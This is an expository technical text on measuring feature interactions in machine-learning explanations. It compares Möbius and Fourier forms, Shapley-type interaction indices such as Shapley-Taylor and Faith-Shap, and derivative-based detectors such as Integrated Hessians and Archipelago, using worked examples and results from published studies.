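*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines parity functions in the same way, but other conventions are common. Counting hidden features instead of present ones reverses the sign of the coefficient for every group with an odd number of features. O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) records outputs as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, so the majority vote has a coefficient of 1/2 for each single feature and −1/2 for the group of three.

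The Möbius form represents AND compactly, with only one nonzero coefficient however many features are involved, but it needs many more for OR. If ten documents state the same fact and any one is enough, all 1,023 nonempty groups of documents have a coefficient of +1 or −1. Some methods therefore treat OR as a separate building block alongside AND.

### Why noise grows in the Möbius form

Suppose each measured output has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, perhaps because the experimenter estimates a success rate from a limited number of attempts. The Möbius coefficient of k features adds and subtracts 2^k outputs, so its error has standard deviation 2^(k/2) × σ, which is 2σ for a pair and 32σ for a group of ten.

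A Fourier coefficient is an average of measurements, so the measurement errors partly cancel. If the experimenter measures all 1,024 subsets of ten features, every Fourier coefficient has an error of σ/32, however many features are in the group.

Part of this advantage disappears when we convert Fourier coefficients into interactions, because the conversion multiplies them by up to 2^k. The average interaction of a pair has an error of 4 × σ/32 = σ/8, which is still far below 2σ. But for all ten features together, the error is 1,024 × σ/32 = 32σ, the same as for the Möbius coefficient, because there are no other features left to average over and the two quantities are identical.

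The comparison for pairs also isn't quite fair, since the Möbius coefficient uses four outputs and the Fourier coefficient uses 1,024. Measuring each of the four outputs 256 times would reduce the Möbius error to σ/8 as well. However, those measurements would be useful mainly for one pair, while the same 1,024 outputs give all the Fourier coefficients.

Small errors in v cause errors in the Fourier coefficients that are small in total, because parity functions are orthonormal. The square of each one averages 1 over all subsets, and the product of two different ones averages 0, so the average squared error in v equals the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. The Möbius form instead uses functions that equal 1 whenever all members of a group are present. These functions overlap heavily, and *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) describes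 their lack of orthogonality as a drawback.

This matters in practice. In the SPEX paper, Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on the Möbius form failed because it amplified noise, and they built SPEX on the Fourier form instead. They recover Möbius coefficients afterwards from the fitted surrogate, using

m(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T),

where the sum runs over every group T that contains S. This is easy to compute when only a few Fourier coefficients are nonzero, but it can be risky. If an experimenter fits a surrogate to uniformly random subsets of 100 features, about 96% of the samples will contain between 40 and 60 features. The Möbius coefficients describe what happens when almost everything is absent, and the data contain practically no such cases. A surrogate can be accurate on typical subsets and still give poor Möbius coefficients.

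Averaged interactions are also hard to measure for large groups. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) analyse a common way to estimate them from a sample of subsets. For one Shapley-type index, their upper bound on the estimate's variance grows in proportion to n^(k − 1) for groups of k ≥ 2 features.

### How much of the variation comes from interactions

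Fourier coefficients also show how much interactions matter overall. If all subsets are equally likely, the variance of the output is the sum of F(S)² over every group except the empty one. Each F(S)² is the part of the variance due to group S, and dividing it by the total variance gives that group's Sobol index.

In the majority vote, the total variance is 1/4. Each single feature contributes 1/16, or 25% of the total, and so does the group of three. The pairs contribute nothing. (O'Donnell's lecture notes mistakenly give half to the single features together and half to the group of three, but the coefficients in the same notes imply 75% and 25%.) The pair contributes a third of the variance for AND and OR, and all of it for XOR.

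Marichal and Mathonet show that these shares also limit how faithful a surrogate can be. The combined share of all groups with up to k members is the R² of the best surrogate that uses terms of order k or lower. For the majority vote, the best surrogate without interactions is −0.25 + 0.5 × (number of features present). It predicts −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 for zero to three features, while the true outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Every prediction is off by 0.25, and R² is 0.75. Adding terms for pairs doesn't improve the fit. An experimenter who tried only these two surrogates might conclude that the features don't interact, although the interaction of every pair is +1 or −1 in every background.

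Grabisch and Labreuche point out that variance shares can also be used to compare effects of different orders, because the shares are all fractions of the same total. From the averages alone, it isn't clear that a feature with an average effect of 2 is twice as important as a pair with an average interaction of 1. An average interaction of size I in a group of k features contributes I²/4^k to the variance, so the feature in this example contributes 1 and the pair contributes 1/16. But squaring discards the sign, which is why AND and OR have identical shares.

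A feature's own share doesn't include its interactions with others. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) distinguishes pure, partial and full effects, which include increasing amounts of higher-order interaction. In the majority vote, each feature accounts for 25% of the variance alone, but for 50% if we also count the interaction of all three. The three 50% shares add up to 150% because each includes the same interaction.

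The shares also depend on how the inputs vary. Grabisch and Labreuche let inputs take any value between 0 and 1 and interpolate the outputs in between. A group of k inputs then contributes F(S)²/3^k to the variance, so larger groups count for less. The three-way interaction in the majority vote accounts for 3.6% of the variance instead of 25%. Published Sobol indices for continuous inputs are therefore not directly comparable with those for features that are either kept or removed.

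### A robot study that chose its own backgrounds

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) measured interactions in OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot arm. Its inputs are images from two cameras, readings of the robot's own position and a written instruction. Kim and Park split each of 30 simulated tasks into three to six phases and treated each input in each phase as a feature, such as the wrist camera in phase 2, so a task had 12 to 24 features. To remove a feature, they replaced that input with an average image, an average position reading or an empty instruction during that phase. The value function was the probability of completing the task. Because an early mistake changes what the cameras record later, they reran the task from the start for each subset of features.

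For every pair of features from different phases, Kim and Park averaged the interaction over 32 backgrounds, sampled so that different sizes were evenly represented. With 22 other features, this gives backgrounds of three features or fewer about 17% of the weight, whereas weighting every subset equally would give them less than 0.05%. Kim and Park say that their measure is an average over these backgrounds and not an approximation of the Shapley interaction index, although its expected value would equal that index if the features in each background were chosen at random for a given size.

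They then remeasured some of the strongest interactions on 32 new backgrounds, along with 60 pairs that had shown almost no interaction. New backgrounds are important because the strongest results in any noisy screening tend to be exaggerated. The interaction averaged +0.18, or 18 percentage points in the success rate, for the 52 positive pairs, −0.07 for the 38 negative pairs, and +0.01 for the 60 pairs that had shown almost none. The negative interactions were less consistent from pair to pair.

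Kim and Park also report that, among 1,046 pairs with a negative interaction in the first screening, the later input was about 3.3 times as useful when the earlier one was missing. This is weaker evidence than the repeat measurements because each feature in a negatively interacting pair has a larger effect without the other, so selecting such pairs makes this result likely.

### Choosing a background

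The right background depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The table shows the interaction between A and B for the majority vote and for three documents that state the same fact.

| Question | Background | Majority vote | Three documents with the same fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are A and B sufficient together when neither is alone? | Empty | +1 | −1 |
| Does the existing output depend on A and B together? | Full | −1 | 0 |
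| How do A and B typically combine? | Average over all subsets | 0 | −0.5 |

The empty background suits questions about whether a group of features is sufficient to produce an output. In the majority vote, A and B together produce the output with no other features present, but neither does so alone. A group can also be sufficient because one of its members is, so interpreting the Möbius coefficient requires looking at the outputs as well.

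The full background suits questions about necessity, such as which parts of a prompt an experimenter would have to delete to change the answer. With this background, the interaction can be zero even when the features are redundant. If a prompt contains three copies of a fact, deleting any two changes nothing because the third remains, so the experimenter would have to delete all three to find that the answer depends on them.

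Kim and Park's results show that the two questions can have different answers. They ranked features by importance, then tested what happened when they removed the top one to five features from the full input and when they kept only those features. Ranking features by their individual effects in the full background worked well for removal. It scored 0.78, compared with 0.81 for Shapley values, and the difference was not statistically clear. When the robot had only the top features, the scores were 0.02 for individual effects and 0.10 for Shapley values. Both are low because a few inputs were rarely enough to complete a task. Pairwise Möbius coefficients would probably be near zero for most of these tasks, since adding two inputs to an empty background would seldom lead to success.

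To measure typical effects, the average should reflect the backgrounds that occur in use. Weighting all subsets equally is a convenient default, but most subsets leave out about half of the features, and a review with half of its words hidden is unlike anything a person would write. Marichal and Mathonet's version of the index gives each feature its own probability of being present, so a document that a search system retrieves for 5% of questions can appear in 5% of the backgrounds. Their formula assumes that features appear independently, which is unrealistic for documents that the system usually retrieves together. For such documents, an experimenter can sample backgrounds from real use instead.

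An average interaction close to zero can mean that two features never interact or that their interactions cancel out. The Fourier coefficients distinguish the two cases. When all backgrounds have equal weight, the variance of a pair's interaction across backgrounds is 16 times the sum of F(T)² over all larger groups T that contain the pair. For A and B in the majority vote, the variance is 16 × 1/16 = 1, so the interaction has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

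## Dividing credit between individual features and groups

Ten features form 1,023 nonempty groups, and each can have its own interaction. Few people would read a list that long, so explanations usually include only groups of up to three features, or only single features and pairs, which total 55.

If a list covers only single features and pairs, the effects of larger groups have no entry of their own, and leaving them out can remove everything of interest. Suppose a model can answer a question only when it has all three of the documents A, B and C, so its output v is 1 with all three and 0 otherwise. The Möbius coefficient of the three together is 1, and all the others are 0. A list of the coefficients for single documents and pairs would contain only zeros, although the three documents together raise the output from 0 to 1.

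The alternative is to divide the effects of larger groups among smaller ones. Several rules do this, and they change the scores of single features as well as pairs. For the three documents, established indices give each document a score of 1/3, 0 or −1/6, depending on the index.

### Why the Shapley axioms leave a choice

Game theorists justify the Shapley value with axioms, which are conditions that they think any reasonable division should meet. Four of them extend naturally to groups:

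- Linearity: if v is a sum of two functions, its scores are the sums of their scores, and multiplying v by a constant multiplies every score by it.
- Symmetry: features that play the same role in v get the same scores.
- Dummy: a feature that adds the same amount in every background scores exactly that amount, and any larger group that includes it scores zero.
- Efficiency: all the scores in the explanation add up to v(all features) − v(none).

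If an explanation scores only single features, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four axioms. If it also scores pairs, many rules do. In the example, symmetry requires every document to have the same score x and every pair the same score y, and efficiency requires 3x + 3y = 1. Linearity and the dummy axiom add no restriction here. So x = 0 with y = 1/3, x = 1/3 with y = 0, and x = −1/6 with y = 1/2 are all acceptable. The designer of an index has to add a condition to get a single answer.

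### The Shapley interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, applied efficiency only to single features, which keep their Shapley values. For larger groups they added a recursive axiom. The interaction of A and B must equal the Shapley value of A when B is always present, minus the Shapley value of A when B is always absent. This is the usual definition of a pairwise interaction, with Shapley values in place of individual effects. Repeating the step gives the scores for larger groups. With n features in total, the result is

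I(S) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] × Δ_S v(T),

where the sum runs over every background T that contains no member of S.

For documents A and B, the background is either empty or C, each with weight 1/2. The interaction is 0 without C and 1 with it, so the pair scores 1/2. The recursive axiom gives the same answer. If B is always present, A and C form a two-way AND, so A's Shapley value is 1/2. If B is absent, A's Shapley value is 0, and the difference is 1/2. Each single document scores 1/3, because it comes last in a third of all orders.

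The three single scores already account for the whole output of 1. Each pair score is a separate measurement of how much two documents interact on average, so adding the pair scores to the single scores doesn't give the output. The sum would be 1/3 for one document, 7/6 for two and 2.5 for all three, but the actual output is 0 for one or two documents and 1 for all three.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that these scores can add up to more than the model's output, and they show that the excess grows with the number of features. In an AND of n features, each pair scores 1/(n − 1), so the pairs add up to n/2. With ten features, the pairs alone total 5, while the output is 1.

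They also object that the index gives every pair a score of zero in a majority vote of three, even though one would expect the features to interact. This objection is less convincing, because a pair's interaction is +1 when the third vote is no and −1 when it is yes, so zero is the correct average.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues restored efficiency for the whole explanation and added an axiom called interaction distribution, which applies to AND functions. An AND function is 1 when every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. If an explanation scores groups of up to k features, any smaller part of the AND group with fewer than k members must score zero, so single features get no credit for an effect that requires a larger group.

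Interaction distribution and the four axioms above leave only one possible index. Any v is a sum of AND functions weighted by their Möbius coefficients, so by linearity it is enough to find the scores for one AND function. Suppose its group has t members, with t at least k. Interaction distribution gives zero to every part of the group with fewer than k members, and the dummy axiom gives zero to every group that includes an outsider, so only the parts with exactly k members remain. Their scores are equal by symmetry and add up to 1 by efficiency, so each is 1 divided by the number of such parts.

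For a general v, a group with fewer than k members scores its Möbius coefficient. A group S with exactly k members scores

(k/n) Σ Δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, |T|),

where T again runs over the backgrounds and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The name comes from the Taylor series, which describes a function by its derivatives at one point and puts whatever is left into a final remainder term. Here that point is the empty background, and the groups of size k hold the remainder.

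If the explanation of the three documents includes only single documents and pairs, each document scores 0, its effect when no other document is present. Each pair scores (2/3) × (0/1 + 1/2) = 1/3, so the scores add up to 1. The zeros correctly show that no document has an effect alone. Two documents also produce nothing without the third, but a reader could take the pair scores to mean that they produce 1/3 of the output. The majority vote also gets 0 for each feature and 1/3 for each pair, so a reader can't tell from these scores whether the model needs two features or all three.

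*Faith-Shap* gives an example in which the Shapley-Taylor index assigns 0 to every individual and every pair, even though most groups earn money. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. A group of s people earns s, minus 0.2 for every pair in the group. Five people earn 3, but all eleven earn 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. Nobody earns anything alone, so every individual scores 0. The pair scores divide the remainder of the full group's earnings, which is also 0, and they must be equal, so each pair scores 0.

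### n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap

In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) keep the Shapley interaction index for the largest groups in the explanation and correct the smaller ones so that the total comes out right. They call the results n-Shapley values, where n is the size of the largest group (k in the notation used here). The score of a group S is

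Σ B(|K|) × I(S ∪ K),

where I is the Shapley interaction index and K runs over all sets of features outside S, including the empty set, that keep S ∪ K within k members. The factors B are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30. They are the coefficients that make the scores efficient.

When the explanation covers only single features and pairs, a feature's score is its Shapley value minus half the total score of the pairs it belongs to. For each of the three documents, this is 1/3 − 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = −1/6. Each pair keeps its score of 1/2, so the total is 1. This method is useful because explanations of different sizes are consistent with each other. Giving each document half the score of every pair it belongs to gives it −1/6 + 1/2 = 1/3, its Shapley value. Bordt and von Luxburg use this to draw each feature's Shapley value as a stack of bars, one for each order of interaction.

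Faith-Shap, the index in the paper of the same name, has a different rationale. The Shapley value is also the solution to a fitting problem, in which the scores of the features in any subset should add up to roughly the model's output on that subset. *Faith-Shap* extends this to groups. For each subset of features, it adds the scores of all the groups inside the subset and compares the total with v. It then chooses the scores that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, with an exact match required for the empty and full sets. A subset of size s, with 0 < s < n, has a weight proportional to

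(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ].

Within the class of indices that come from such a fit, this is the only one that meets the four axioms.

With three documents, subsets of one and subsets of two have equal weight. The scores predict x for one document, 2x + y for two and 3x + 3y for three. The last must equal 1, so y = 1/3 − x and the prediction for two documents is x + 1/3. The true output is 0 for one or two documents, so the best x minimises x² + (x + 1/3)². This gives x = −1/6 and y = 1/2.

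There is also a closed formula in terms of Möbius coefficients. A group S with up to k members scores

m(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) × [ |S| / (k + |S|) ] × C(k, |S|) × Σ [ C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|) ] × m(T),

where T runs over the groups that contain S and have more than k members. For a single document this gives −(1/3) × 2 × (1/4) = −1/6, and for a pair it gives (1/2) × 1 × 1 = 1/2, as before.

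Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values give the same results here, but not always. For an AND of four features, again stopping at pairs, the n-Shapley values are −1/4 for each feature and 1/3 for each pair, while Faith-Shap gives −1/5 and 3/10.

The next table compares the results for the three documents. All four indices meet the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms. The last column adds up the scores within each subset to predict the output with one, two and three documents. The true outputs are 0, 0 and 1.

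| Index | Efficiency | Interaction distribution | Each document | Each pair | Predicted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | Single features only | No | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3, 7/6, 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1/3 | 0, 1/3, 1 |
| n-Shapley values | Yes | No | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6, 1/6, 1 |
| Faith-Shap | Yes | No | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6, 1/6, 1 |

A score of −1/6 is negative because that improves the overall fit, or balances the total. It wrongly suggests that each document on its own makes the answer worse and that pairs more than make up for the damage. Dhamdhere and colleagues raise this objection to the pairwise correction, using a function that adds 1 for each of three features and a further c when all three are present. The corrected score of each feature is 1 − c/6. (Their paper prints 1 − c/3, but its own formula gives 1 − c/6.) When c is above 6, every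 feature has a negative score even though adding it always raises the output.

The same caution applies to real text. *Faith-Shap* analyses how a BERT-based sentiment classifier rates a film review that begins "I have Never forgot this movie". The pair "Never" and "forgot" scored +0.818, while each word had a negative score. The negative scores don't establish that each word lowers the rating by itself, although that is plausible. Testing it requires the classifier's output with only that word present.

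Faith-Shap does better on the task with eleven people. It gives about 0.95 to each person and −0.19 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the payment rule. But it also predicts that someone working alone earns 0.95, when that person earns nothing.

### Each index as a mixture of backgrounds

These indices are more similar than their formulas suggest. Suppose that every feature outside a pair is present with probability p. For the three documents, the expected interaction of A and B is p, because the interaction is 1 when C is present and 0 when C is absent. For the majority vote, it is 1 − 2p, as before. In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal prove that a large class of indices average this expected interaction over some distribution of p. The papers on Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap derive similar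 results for the largest groups each index covers.

| Score for a pair | Distribution of p | Three documents | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | Always 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, stopping at pairs | Density 2(1 − p), so mostly small backgrounds | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley interaction index | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Banzhaf index | Always 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap, stopping at pairs | Density 6p(1 − p), so mostly middle-sized backgrounds | 1/2 | 0 |
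| Chaining index | Density 2p, so mostly large backgrounds | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Interaction in the full background | Always 1 | 1 | −1 |

For pairs, choosing an index means choosing how much weight to give small and large backgrounds. Depending on that choice, the same pair in the majority vote can score anything from 1 to −1. Marichal and Roubens proposed the chaining index, an alternative extension of the Shapley value.

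### Whether axioms can settle the matter

Axioms are useful because they let people debate a few conditions instead of an arbitrary-looking formula. The Shapley-Taylor index is the only index that satisfies efficiency, interaction distribution and three other axioms, so anyone who dislikes its results can ask which of the five is at fault.

Critics reply that choosing the axioms is itself a judgement. Researchers working on these indices reject each other's axioms, which is good evidence for the critics' view. *Faith-Shap* describes both the recursive axiom and interaction distribution as less natural than the original Shapley axioms. Fujimoto and colleagues call the recursive axiom "tailor-made" and replace it with one they find easier to interpret.

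Their work also shows how much the interaction score can depend on one axiom. They call documents A and B a partnership because having only one of them is no better than having neither. One axiom treats the partners as a single merged player and sets their interaction equal to that player's Shapley value. The merged player and C then form a two-way AND, so the interaction is 1/2. Another axiom multiplies one partner's score by a factor that depends only on the size of the partnership. The factor for two partners is 2, so the interaction is 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Both axioms sound reasonable, but with the other conditions unchanged, the merging axiom leads to the Shapley interaction index and the multiplying axiom to the chaining index.

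Faith-Shap has the same problem, because its uniqueness depends on requiring the scores to come from a weighted fit, which is effectively a further condition. Efficiency is also open to question. *Faith-Shap* describes a related index, Faith-Banzhaf, that gives all subsets equal weight and doesn't have to match the full output. For the three documents, Faith-Banzhaf's predictions are off by 1/8 on every subset, for a total squared error of 0.125. Faith-Shap's are exact on the empty and full sets but off by 1/6 on the other six, for a total of 0.167. Efficiency makes sense when accounting for one particular output, but it worsens the fit when predicting what the model does with features missing.

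Defenders can reasonably reply that the indices disagree only about how to divide the effects of groups larger than those the explanation scores. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all give identical scores when no interaction in v is larger than the largest group they score. If the explanation of the three documents extends to triples, all three indices give 1 to the full group and 0 to everything else. This result doesn't hold for the Shapley interaction index, which still gives 1/3 to each document and 1/2 to each pair. It also doesn't help when interactions involve too many features for a readable explanation to include.

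Another objection is that these scores don't correspond to a definite causal question, which would specify a change and a starting point. Deleting document A from the full set lowers the output by 1, while supplying A alone changes nothing. The Shapley value of 1/3 measures neither effect, since it averages over orders of arrival that nobody plans to carry out. The score of −1/6 is even harder to defend in causal terms, because adding A never lowers the output, whichever other documents are present. It also violates the monotonicity axiom that Fujimoto and colleagues use, under which a feature can't score below zero if adding features never lowers the output.

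One reply is that every v(S) can come from a real experiment on the model, so an average of interactions is an average of causal effects, like the average effect of a treatment in a clinical trial. This is right for indices that average over backgrounds, if the removal method is a real intervention. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) summarise an argument by Janzing and colleagues that removing a feature should break its connection with the features that remain. Averaging over cases consistent with the remaining features keeps that connection, so it can show interactions that come from the data rather than the model.

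The reply doesn't justify Faith-Shap's negative single scores. The only defence of those scores is that they are coefficients in a fit, which should be judged by how well it predicts. The reply also doesn't explain why anyone should prefer one average to another. A clinical trial averages over patients like those who will receive the treatment, but the Shapley weights have no such connection to how people use a model. The critics are therefore right that axioms can't replace a decision about purpose. Bordt and von Luxburg themselves don't claim that Shapley values suit every function.

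### What to report with the scores

A score is hard to interpret without the name of the index and the size of the largest group included in the explanation. The size matters even for single features under Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values, because their scores change when the explanation includes larger groups. Reporting the sum of the scores next to v(all features) − v(none) lets readers see whether the scores add up to that difference.

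The method used to remove features can matter more than the choice of interaction index. Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks to recognise correctly nested brackets until they made no errors, which made it fairly certain what rule the networks had learned. They then scored each combination of index and removal method on how highly it ranked the interactions between matching brackets, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. When zeros replaced the removed brackets, the Shapley interaction index scored 0.56 and Shapley-Taylor 0.58. When brackets of the other type replaced them, both scored almost exactly 1. For any given removal method, the two indices differed by at most 0.075. They also compared interactions in RoBERTa, a language model, with the grammatical structure of English sentences. The removal method again changed the scores more than the index did, but this time both indices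 did best with zeros. These tests measured only how the indices rank pairs, though, and the indices differ most in the size and sign of their scores.

Readers also need to know how much the explanation leaves out. The most direct measure is the prediction error on subsets not used to calculate the scores. Bordt and von Luxburg suggest another measure, the average size of the interacting groups, with each group weighted by the absolute value of its Möbius coefficient. For a single input, this average is 3 for the three documents and 2.4 for the majority vote, so an explanation limited to pairs is incomplete in both cases. A high value doesn't always mean that a model is hard to explain. One classifier they tested simply copies the labels of the most similar known examples, yet it had very high-order interactions.

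Sampling error can also look like interaction. When Bordt and von Luxburg analysed the same classifier using 500 sampled replacement values for each subset, they found interactions among four and five features that partly disappeared with 5,000 values. The scores of single features were already accurate with 500.

Reporting more than one index takes little extra computation and helps check whether a conclusion depends on which index is used. Thies and colleagues can compute up to ten from a single surrogate without running the model again. If a pair of features has a positive score under Shapley-Taylor and a negative one under the chaining index, its interaction probably changes sign between small and large backgrounds, and one can check this in the raw outputs.

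A study should always report the raw outputs for the few groups that support its main claims. For the three documents, these are seven zeros and a 1, which are easier to understand than any of the scores above.

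## Detecting interactions from derivatives and chosen comparisons

Interaction indices average over many backgrounds, so estimating them can take many runs of the model. Using derivatives, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the input, can reduce the number of runs. So can comparing outputs in only a few chosen backgrounds.

Measuring whether features interact is different from measuring how much credit the group deserves, and the two results can have opposite signs. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a review's sentiment score by 3, and together lower it by 4. Their joint effect is −4, but their interaction is −4 + 3 + 3 = +2 because the words are partly redundant. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use the same two words to argue that the pair's score should be negative. They therefore use the interaction to decide which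 features belong together, and the joint effect to score the group.

### Mixed second derivatives

The derivative of a model's output f with respect to one feature is the rate at which the output changes for a small change in that feature. The mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, measures how this rate changes as a second feature changes. If the two features' effects add, so that f = g(x₁) + h(x₂), the derivative with respect to x₁ doesn't depend on x₂, and the mixed derivative is zero everywhere. A nonzero value at any point therefore proves that the features interact.

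Let 0 stand for an absent feature and 1 for a present one. For a smooth function f, integrating the mixed derivative over the unit square gives f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), which is the pairwise interaction that ablation measures.

The mixed derivative for two features can depend on the values of the others. For example, the formula x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃ is a smooth version of the majority vote of three features. Its mixed derivative for the first two is 1 − 2x₃, which is 1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) gives the usual test, which averages the square of the mixed derivative over many inputs so that positive and negative values don't cancel. If x₃ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the mixed derivative averages 0, but its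 square averages 1/3.

This test fails for networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the network is piecewise linear, meaning its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. Second derivatives are zero on the flat pieces and don't exist at the creases. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are present and 0 in the other three cases, so it is an AND with an interaction of +1. But its mixed derivative is zero everywhere except on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where a random input almost never falls. Many language models use smooth activation functions, which avoids this problem.

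### Integrated Hessians

The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of a function. Joseph Janizek, Pascal Sturmfels and Su-In Lee used it in Integrated Hessians, a 2020 extension of a single-feature method called integrated gradients. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a reference input b, such as a blank text, to the real input x, and adds up the derivative along the way:

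φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b), for α from 0 to 1.

These scores add up to f(x) − f(b). Integrated Hessians applies the same procedure to φᵢ itself, to find how much of feature i's score comes from feature j. For two different features the result is

ψᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫∫ αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ at the point b + αβ(x − b), for α and β from 0 to 1.

Both integrals run along the same line, so they reduce to a single integral that weights the point a fraction t of the way along by −t ln t. This weight peaks at t ≈ 0.37 and is zero at both ends, so the curvature at the real input contributes nothing.

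Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, use the function x₁ + x₁x₂² to show a weakness of Integrated Hessians. When both features equal 1 and the reference is 0, the first feature alone gives 1, the second alone gives 0, and both together give 2, so the interaction is 1. Integrated Hessians assigns only 4/9 to the pair. The other 5/9 goes to the entries for single features, including 4/9 to the second feature, which has no effect alone.

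For a ReLU network, the experimenter first has to smooth the activation function, usually by replacing it with softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, which approaches ReLU as β grows. In the AND example above, smoothing with β = 1 reduces the interaction between the two features from 1 to 0.24, so the scores would describe a very different function. With β = 10, the interaction is 0.86. Larger values come closer to the original network but concentrate the curvature in a narrow spike, which is easy to miss when sampling points along the line. Even with perfect sampling and a very large β, Integrated Hessians gives the pair about 0.35 and each single feature about 0.33, although neither feature affects the output without the other.

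### Candidates from the weights

Testing every pair separately is slow and produces false positives. Forty features form 780 pairs, and tests at the 5% level would flag about 39 of them even if no features interacted. Neural Interaction Detection, which Tsang, Cheng and Liu published in 2018, finds candidate interactions from the weights of a trained feedforward network. According to the survey by Tsang and colleagues, it traces strong weights from the features to the network's hidden units and selects features that feed strongly into the same unit as candidates.

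This is quick, but shared weights are only indirect evidence. A hidden unit that stays on a straight part of its activation function just adds its inputs, so they don't interact there. The weights are also the same for every input, so they can't show which interactions matter for a particular input.

### Archipelago

Archipelago, the method in the 2020 paper by Tsang and colleagues, needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on ReLU networks. For each pair of features, its detector computes the interaction once with every other feature present and once with every other feature absent, then averages the squares of the two results. Testing all pairs of n features takes n² + n + 2 outputs. For 20 features that is 422, compared with about a million to measure every subset.

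In the majority vote of three, each pair has an interaction of −1 in one of these two backgrounds and +1 in the other. The interactions average to 0, but their squares average to 1, so the detector flags every pair. Squaring avoids cancellation, but it also removes the sign, so a pair with an interaction of +1 in both backgrounds would get the same score.

Squaring doesn't help when the interaction occurs only in backgrounds that the detector skips. In a majority vote of five features, no pair can affect the outcome when the other three are all absent or all present, so a detector that checks only those two backgrounds scores every pair 0. The interaction is +1 when one of the other three is present and −1 when two are. These cases make up six of the eight backgrounds, so averaging the squares over all eight would give 0.75.

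Tsang and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. They argue that a blank is meaningless, so a mixture of real words and blanks should not create a special interaction among more than three features. This is plausible for many sentences, but the majority vote of five breaks the assumption even though its blanks are meaningless. An output that crosses a threshold partway between no features and all of them is enough to break it.

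They also tested the shortcut on BERT and on ResNet152, an image classifier. Adding random backgrounds to the two chosen ones changed the list of top pairs relatively little. This somewhat supports the shortcut, although each additional background also has less weight in the average.

Archipelago merges overlapping pairs into groups, so if A interacts with B and B with C, all three form one group. A group's score is v(group) − v(none). The scores add up to the model's total change in output if no interaction crosses the boundary between groups. In the majority vote of five, however, the detector would put each feature in its own group with a score of 0, although the full output is 1. Merging too many pairs puts every feature in a single group. Tsang and colleagues kept only the top three pairs for their text examples and the top five for chest X-rays.

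The tests of Archipelago's detector used four artificial functions of 40 features and a measure on which 1 is a perfect ranking of feature pairs and 0.5 is chance. On a function made of products, Neural Interaction Detection scored 0.94 and every other method scored 1. The other three functions consisted mainly of all-or-nothing conditions on 20 features. On these, Archipelago again scored 1, while the competing methods that could run on them scored between 0.48 and 0.56.

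Those three functions suited Archipelago because most of their interactions appear in the two backgrounds it uses. Two features in a 20-feature AND interact only when the other 18 are in the right state, which happens in one of every 262,144 uniformly random backgrounds on average. The results are also weak evidence against the Shapley interaction index, which scored 0.50 on the function with two 20-feature ANDs. Computed exactly, the index would be positive for every pair inside either AND and zero for all other pairs, so the poor score must come from estimating it.

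Tsang and colleagues compared the top and bottom 10% of group scores with human labels. On film reviews, Archipelago's phrase scores correlated at 0.84 with people's sentiment ratings, compared with 0.79 for the next best method and 0.29 for the Shapley-Taylor index. On image segments, Archipelago scored 0.92 on the same kind of ranking measure, against 0.79 for integrated gradients. The comparison with Shapley-Taylor is unfair because people rated the sentiment of the whole phrase, which is close to what a joint effect measures, while an interaction index measures only the surplus.

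### HETA and curvature in language models

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) apply second derivatives to larger language models. HETA scores each token of a prompt by its influence on one token of the answer:

score = gate × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × information).

The gate estimates how much the model's attention carries from the prompt token to the point of prediction. The curvature term is the size of certain second derivatives of the answer token's log-probability. The information term measures how far the model's predictions shift when the experimenter masks the prompt token.

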